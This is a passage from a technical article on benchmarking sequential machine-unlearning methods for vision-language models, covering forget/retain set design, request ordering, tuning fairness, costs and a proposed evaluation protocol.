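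Avoiding the sequence does not account for all of the improvement. On Qwen2-VL after 50 requests, direct addition of the adapters gave 47.9% forget accuracy and 80.7% retained accuracy, compared with 15.2% and 47.8% for sequential gradient difference. Direct addition preserved more knowledge but removed less of what was meant to be forgotten, so the gap between retained and forget accuracy was about 33 points for both methods. With MCU's adjustments, the gap grew to 54 points. On LLaVA, five existing merging methods retained only 35% to 39%, less than sequential gradient difference, while MCU retained 67.4%.

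In one analysis, Wang and colleagues merged the first 20 adapters with one left out, then tested the model on the people whose adapter was missing. If each adapter affected only its own targets, accuracy on these people should have been almost as high as the original model's. Before the direction adjustment, it was on average only 5.6 points higher than after unlearning with their own adapter, and in one case it was lower. After the adjustment, the average difference was 12.6 points. The researchers treat this spillover as partly useful because requests can reinforce each other, but it may also reduce accuracy on people outside the retain set who have not asked for deletion. Retained accuracy would not reveal this loss if the adapters had specifically learned to protect the retain set.

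MCU's stability scores on Qwen2-VL after 100 requests were 1.10 for RSR and 1.12 for FR, and its fluency was 1.99 out of 2. Its FR is worse than MANU's 0.34, which again shows that a low FR means little without the other measures. An RSR of 1.10 allows at most 9.9 points of movement over nine intervals, but MCU's retained accuracy on image questions fell by 16 points between requests 10 and 100. The two figures may describe different questions, because RSR covers only masked images.

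The older methods' scores in that comparison may also come from the wrong model. The merging paper labels them as Qwen2-VL results, but they fit the LLaVA results better, and they include scores for the KL penalty after 100 requests, when that method had no valid forget or retained results on Qwen2-VL.

External utility is also uncertain because two papers report different scores for MMUnlearner. After 100 requests, MCU scored 76.8% on VQAv2 with Qwen2-VL, the same as the original model. The merging paper reports 48.0% for MMUnlearner on this test, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 68.0% in the ICU-Bench paper. MCU therefore leads by either 28.8 or 8.8 points, depending on the figure used. The merging paper reports no VQAv2 results for LLaVA, the model on which MMUnlearner had good retained accuracy but general ability collapsed.

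## Rules for comparing methods fairly, as they stand in late 2026

A 20-point disagreement like the one over MMUnlearner's VQAv2 score could reverse a ranking. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that results are hard to compare because studies define the target differently, assume different access to the model and data, and use their scores to support different claims. Researchers have not agreed on one set of rules, but recent experiments show which choices a benchmark has to hold constant.

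### The starting model and what it knows

Every method should start from the same original model and continue from its own previous result at each later stage. An unclear starting point can undermine a comparison. For example, *AIM*, which makes image-reading models forget people, uses a sequence of growing forget sets. Its description of the step from 10% to 15% of the data does not make clear whether the starting model had forgotten the first 10% in two requests of 5% or all at once.

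With gradient ascent, retained accuracy was 96.2% after two requests and 0.3% after the single larger request. After the step to 15%, it was 0.1%. If that step started from the single-request model, accuracy had already collapsed, so the result is not evidence that repeated requests cause harm. Researchers can remove this doubt by publishing the exact checkpoint that each stage started from.

They also need to show that the original model knew the material. These are *AIM*'s forget accuracies for a LLaVA model on two benchmarks, in per cent, with 10% of the data to forget:

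| Benchmark | Original model | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench, four options per question | 43.2 | 39.2 |
| ReMem, written answers checked for keywords | 91.7 | 38.3 |

The final scores are almost equal, but the method removed very different amounts of knowledge. A correction for the starting level is

share removed = (original score − unlearned score) / (original score − target score).

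On MLLMU-Bench, with guessing (25%) as the target, this ratio is 4.0/18.2, or 22%. On ReMem it is 58% even with a target of zero. When the original model knows little, a benchmark has little room to separate good methods from bad ones.

In MLUBench, Li and colleagues kept only questions that both of their LLaVA models could answer. Other models may not know those answers, so testers should repeat the check for every model they use. They should also discard the questions a model can't answer before running any unlearning method. Otherwise, they could drop questions on which their preferred method does badly.

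### Forget and retain sets that change with each request

Let D be everyone in the benchmark. After request t, the people who should still be known are

Rₜ = D minus everyone in F₁ to Fₜ.

A person belongs to the retain set until their own deletion request arrives, then moves permanently to the forget set. The retain set at stage t, Rₜ, can therefore include both people who will request deletion later and people who never will. Testers should score the two groups separately. The people who never ask are the same at every stage, so a change in their score reflects a change in the model. Scores for those who will ask later show collateral damage from earlier requests. This group also makes the task harder, because a method may reinforce information about a person for several stages before it has to remove that information.

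Ready-made forget sets may not fit together in this way. Everyone in ReMem's standard 5% set is also in its 10% set, but *AIM* reports that the 15% set breaks this pattern.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 500 people, with 50 in its 10% forget set and 75 in its 15% forget set, and ten of the 50 are missing from the 75. Those ten then count among the 425 people to retain. A model that had properly forgotten them would lose up to 2.4 points of retained accuracy, while a model that had regained knowledge of them would score higher.

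The developers avoided this by adding people from the retain pool to the 10% set. Their new set is not equivalent to the standard one. The original model answered 94.4% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 100% for the standard 15% set, so the sequence cannot be compared directly with a single 15% request. The nested sets do allow such a comparison:

| Route to forgetting the same 10% | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy |
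|---|---|---|
| One request | 38.3 | 78.8 |
| Two requests of 5% | 41.7 | 69.3 |

Splitting the deletion in two lowered retained accuracy by 9.5 points, although this result comes from a single random seed. In the same paper, the developers describe all of ReMem's forget sets as nested, which contradicts their account of the 15% set. Percentages and labels are evidently not enough to define a forget set, so benchmark designers should publish the lists of people and check them with a program.

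Similarly, Wang and colleagues do not state whether anyone in ICU-Bench's retain sets is deleted later. The sequence removes 700 of the 1,000 people, and each of the ten retain sets contains 180 people. The 300 people who are never deleted could fill all ten sets if each appeared in six on average. But if the first retain set were a random sample of the 930 people outside the first batch, about 122 of its 180 members would be deleted later.

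This affects one of the benchmark's main findings. The researchers track accuracy on the first request's retain set through all 100 stages and treat its decline as accumulated damage. If later requests delete some of that data, part of the decline is successful unlearning. The same applies to the historical retain set, which combines the retain sets from earlier batches.

According to MLUBench's published lists, no retained entity in its main sequence appears in any later forget set. This makes the retain scores easy to interpret, but the sequence never tests whether a method can remove something it previously protected.

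A method that trains on retained examples must also stop using a person's examples once that person asks for deletion. *AIM* uses no retained images at that point. It relies on a stored summary of how much each weight matters for everyone in the training data, and subtracts the part that belongs to the people being deleted. Over a series of requests, it must also subtract the parts that belong to people in earlier requests, or it would protect knowledge of people it was already supposed to remove.

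### Request order and testing schedule

The order of requests can favour a method by chance. A large or unusual request may harm a weakened model more than a fresh one, and related people may be easier to forget when their requests come close together than when they are far apart. Four requests have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so testers can only sample them. Li and colleagues tried one alternative order, C, A, B, D. Their method stayed above 0.88 on both scores, while the others again fell to near zero after one or two further requests.

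Every method should face the same orders, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two methods have these retained accuracies:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 72 | 60 | 66 |
| Method B | 70 | 57 | 64 |

The ranges overlap, but A beats B by two or three points on every order. If one team had tested A only on order 1 and another had tested B only on order 2, A would have appeared to lead by 15 points. A useful sample of orders would include a random order, its reverse, and one that groups related people. Reversing the order puts the first group last, which helps separate the effect of a group's position from the effect of its content.

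The testing schedule should also be fixed, because some methods' scores rise and fall, as gradient difference did in PCH, and a team that picks its own test points can pick the flattering ones. Wang and colleagues fix the test points in ICU-Bench but measure retained accuracy only after every tenth request, so a low forget score at request 14 has no retain score beside it to show whether the model is collapsing. When computation is limited, it is better to run the forget and retain tests together at fewer stages.

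A method might also save up requests and carry them out ten at a time. Researchers should still test it after each request arrives, because people whose requests are waiting have no protection yet.

### Tuning effort and access to retained data

A method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. *AIM*'s loss has three terms: one rewards refusals, one pushes the features of all the images in the same direction, and one limits the size of the change. The developers tried four sets of weights for these terms on ReMem's 10% forget set:

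| Weights (refusal : direction : size) | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 76.7 | 97.8 |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | 75.0 | 95.4 |
| 1 : 10 : 0.1 (used in the main results) | 38.3 | 78.8 |
| 1 : 1 : 0.1 | 10.0 | 38.6 |

The same method leaves most of the material it should remove or destroys most of what it should keep, depending on the weights, so a poor result from a single attempt at a competing method may reflect an unlucky setting. In this study, gradient ascent and NPO each ran for one pass over the data because they collapsed on their usual schedules. That limit helped them, but a lower learning rate might have helped more.

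Testers can equalise the effort spent tuning each method by trying the same number of settings for each and choosing among them by the same rule. Giving every method identical settings would be unfair, since a learning rate that suits one may ruin another's results. Wang and colleagues chose settings for each method but used the same ones for both LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, and those settings may suit one model better than the other.

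When unlearning requests come in a series, researchers also have to decide when to tune. Tuning only on the first request favours aggressive settings, because the damage they cause may not show until later. Researchers can instead try every setting on a pilot sequence with different people and keep the best one fixed, or retune at every stage. With 27 settings and ten stages, both options take 270 unlearning runs. Retuning can respond to gradual damage, but it requires fresh labelled questions at each stage, and a developer may no longer be allowed to keep questions about people it has deleted. Fixed settings are closer to real use. Either option is fair if it is applied to every method.

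Access to retained data gives another advantage. *AIM*'s developers group methods by this access, as in these results for ReMem's 10% set:

| Method | Retained data available during unlearning | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | None | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| NPO | None | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| AIM | Stored summary only | 38.3 | 78.8 |
| KL penalty | Yes | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| MMUnlearner | Yes | 0.0 | 22.1 |
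| Gradient difference | Yes | 0.0 | 88.6 |
| MANU | Yes | 20.0 | 98.4 |

When all methods are ranked together, gradient difference and MANU beat AIM on both measures. Among methods that see no retained images, AIM is the only one that leaves a usable model. Grouping methods by whether they see retained images makes both results visible, but the developers place AIM with gradient ascent and NPO. AIM belongs in a separate category because, unlike those two, it uses a stored summary of all the training images, including those of the retained people.

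Methods that train on retained data can learn the answers to the retained questions, as in SUITE's tests. At request 50 in ICU-Bench, a LLaVA model unlearned by NPO with retain-set training answered 88.2% of retained image questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the untouched model. But its VQAv2 score was 32.3%, compared with the untouched model's 69.3%. Benchmark designers should therefore give every method the same retained examples and reserve other retained people, or at least other questions about the same people, for testing.

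### Costs and failed runs

A method that takes a hundred times as much computation should have to show a benefit. Wang and colleagues publish the time for one pass over a request and the number of passes per request, from which the total for the sequence follows:

| Method | Seconds per pass | Passes per request | Hours for 100 requests | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 20 | 3 | 1.7 | 36.3 |
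| MANU | 71 | 4 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
| Gradient difference | 300 | 3 | 25 | 38.7 |
| KL penalty | 600 | 3 | 50 | 28.9 |
| MMUnlearner | 594 | 4 | 66 | 30.1 |
| NPO | 831 | 3 | 69 | 41.8 |

These figures cover only the work done when a request arrives. AIM also needs its summary before the first request, and a method with a router needs extra computation for every question that users ask. A complete account has the form

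total cost = preparation + (requests × cost per request) + (questions × cost per question).

Li and colleagues report that training a LUMoE adapter takes about 11 minutes and routing each question takes about two seconds. Routing a million questions would take about 23 days of computing time, split across the developer's machines. Each adapter is about 170 megabytes, so 300 would need about 51 gigabytes.

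Failed runs also have to stay in the results. Suppose method A scores 70 under three request orders and collapses under two others, while method B scores 60 under all five. A leads by 70 to 60 if the researchers drop the collapsed runs, but B leads by 60 to 42 if they count them as zero.

Papers record failure in different ways. *AIM* prints the near-zero scores. Wang and colleagues print a dash for both collapse and unstable training, so readers cannot tell which occurred. Results are also missing where MMUnlearner ran out of memory on a larger LLaVA model, but this reflects a hardware limit and is not evidence about forgetting. A benchmark should define collapse in advance, for example by fluency and external utility, report the stage at which it happened, and give no credit for a collapsed model's low forget accuracy.

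### Whether filters and adapters belong in the same ranking

Researchers disagree about whether methods like O3 and LUMoE, which leave the original weights unchanged, compete with those that rewrite them.

Feng and colleagues judge a method by its outputs and the resources it uses. To them, changing the prompt, the retrieved documents or the way the model chooses words can count as unlearning, as can changing the weights. This makes sense for people who can only send questions to a hosted service. LUMoE did well by this standard, as its forget score stayed at 0.95 or higher against prompts designed to break through its refusals, and its scores on general tests fell by less than 0.6% over the whole sequence.

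Xu and colleagues distinguish blocking an output from removing the information behind it, which someone may still recover if the output is only blocked. As with O3, anyone who obtains LUMoE's base model can run it without the adapters. The router also has to compare each question with the names from earlier requests, so for private people, the developer must keep a list of those who asked to be forgotten.

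*SoK* bases the choice between removal and output control on the purpose of unlearning. Data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while blocking harmful knowledge may require only control over the output. This is a reason to state the purpose before ranking methods, but it does not settle how to compare methods that serve the same purpose.

Another problem with LUMoE's ranking is that the competing methods did not have its commercial router, GLM-4V-Plus. Much of the result depends on this router. When GPT-4o replaced it, the forget score on request C fell from 0.99 to 0.81. The benchmark rewards refusals, so a router that returned a fixed refusal, with no adapter, would probably score about as well as LUMoE. A fair comparison would include this router-only system or give every method the same router.

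O3 had the opposite problem in PCH, where the software for the general tests could not run O3's detector. Readers therefore cannot see whether the detector wrongly interferes with ordinary questions, one of the main risks of such a design. Testers can avoid this gap by sending questions to the complete system, as a user would, and scoring the answers.

Readers would be better served by two rankings, one for hosted services and one for downloadable models. The hosted ranking would be open to any method and would include the router's errors and overhead. For the downloadable ranking, testers would first remove every detachable part. LUMoE would then be identical to the original model and would score as having forgotten nothing. A method that permanently merges its adapters into the weights could enter both rankings, provided the developer does not also release the original weights.

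### Shared rules in competitions and common software

SemEval-2025 Task 4, a competition on removing sensitive content from language models, applied several of these rules. All teams worked on the same models, which removed differences in starting knowledge. Their methods had to finish within a time limit, which ruled out full retraining disguised as unlearning but did not limit how long teams spent tuning beforehand. The models also had to keep a minimum level of general ability, so a team could not win with a model that had forgotten everything.

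The NeurIPS competition multiplied the forgetting score by the share of accuracy that the model kept, so every lost point of accuracy lowered the final score. A minimum instead excludes any model that falls below it and does not penalize the others for lost accuracy.

In a long series of requests, the minimum score must be set relative to the original model's score. If each stage only had to keep 95% of the previous stage's score, a model could fall to about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of its original score after ten requests without breaking the rule.

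Shared software can enforce some of the rules outside a competition. *MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024) provides a package of data splits, models and method implementations, with a leaderboard, and covers several types of data, including speech and video. Using the same package removes many accidental differences between papers, but a leaderboard cannot equalise tuning, because one team may make many more attempts than another before submitting.

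### Two schemes for reporting the results

Two surveys propose ways to organise the evidence. Xu and colleagues use six dimensions, while Feng and colleagues use three goals:

| What the tester checks | Xu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the target is gone | Efficacy | Target suppression |
| Whether it stays hidden under altered prompts or attacks | Robustness | Target suppression, in the worst case |
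| Whether other answers have changed | Specificity | Distribution preservation, in general and close to the target |
| Whether the model keeps its abilities | Utility | Part of distribution preservation |
| Whether the target returns after later updates | Persistence | Not a separate goal |
| Whether the tests cover every place that holds the target | Completeness | Not a separate goal |
| What the method costs | Recorded separately | Operator cost |

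The schemes also differ in how they reach a verdict. Xu and colleagues define a pass. Let V be the remaining influence of the target, Q the retained utility and D the change in unrelated behaviour. The method passes only if

V ≤ ε, Q ≥ η and D ≤ κ

on every route by which the information could emerge, under every attack tested and at every observation time. The tester must set the limits ε, η and κ in advance. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported, even if all the completed tests went well.

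Feng and colleagues treat unlearning as an optimisation problem. The worst-case chance of producing the target must stay below a limit, and among the methods that achieve this, the best one minimises

general distortion + λ × distortion close to the target + μ × cost.

The choice of weights λ and μ can change which method wins. Suppose method A has a total distortion of 0.10 and a cost of 1, while method B has a distortion of 0.05 and a cost of 3. With μ = 0.01, B has the lower, better score, 0.08 against 0.11. With μ = 0.05, A has the better score, 0.15 against 0.20. Researchers who use such a formula should fix the weights before they see the results and publish each part of the score separately.

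The pass rule avoids these weights, but it becomes very strict as the number of tests grows. Suppose a satisfactory model has a 1% chance of failing any one test by chance. If the tests are independent, it has a 58% probability of passing all of them when there are 55, and almost none when there are 5,050. The tester therefore has to allow for random error, and the survey calls for a rule on this to be set in advance.

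For repeated requests, the six-part scheme is the better basis because it includes persistence. It also covers whether information survives outside the model, for example in a search index or an agent's stored memory, which testing only the weights would miss. The three-part scheme's separate measure of damage close to the target is worth borrowing, as is its inclusion of cost in the main result.

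### A protocol and what it costs to run

The following steps combine these rules for a series of T requests:

1. State the purpose, and whether outsiders can send questions only or download the weights. Rank the methods for these two cases separately.
2. Publish the members of every forget set and of a retain group that nobody will ever delete. Check by program that no one appears in two requests and that deleted people leave every later retain set.
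3. Give all methods the same original model. Test it on all the questions, and discard those it cannot answer before any unlearning starts.
4. Fix several request orders, including one that groups related people, and use all of them for every method.
5. Give each method the same retained examples and the same number of trial settings. Choose the settings by one rule on a separate pilot sequence, then freeze them.
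6. Choose the test stages in advance, and train a reference model for as many of them as the budget allows.
7. At each test stage, test the current forget set, every earlier one separately, the people still waiting, the permanent retain group, external utility and fluency.
8. Keep collapsed runs in the results and record when they collapsed.
9. After the last request, run recovery tests on early, middle and late groups.
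10. Publish the full table for every order, the untouched model's scores and all the costs. Calculate summary scores only by formulas fixed in advance.

Step 7 is expensive because the number of groups grows with every request. Stage 1 has one forget set to test, stage 2 has two, and stage T has T, so a full table needs

1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2

cells. That is 55 cells for ten stages and 5,050 for 100. Wang and colleagues keep their published tables to 55 cells by combining the 100 requests into ten batches.

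Each ICU-Bench request covers seven people with 15 multiple-choice questions each, or 105 questions. A full table for 100 requests would require 530,250 answers for one method and one order. Six methods and three orders would require about 9.5 million, before any tests of retained knowledge or general ability. Grouping the requests into ten batches would reduce this to about one million. Including the untouched model adds little computation, because its weights never change and it needs to answer each question only once.

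Testers can also keep the individual requests and test at fewer stages. Testing after requests 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 takes 188 cells, less than 4% of the full table. Three orders of the same 100 requests share a final reference model, so they need 19 reference models for these seven stages, compared with 298 for every stage. This schedule would miss a rebound that appeared and disappeared between requests 50 and 100. Testing the first group at every stage would detect such a rebound for the people whose requests came first, and would add 93 cells.
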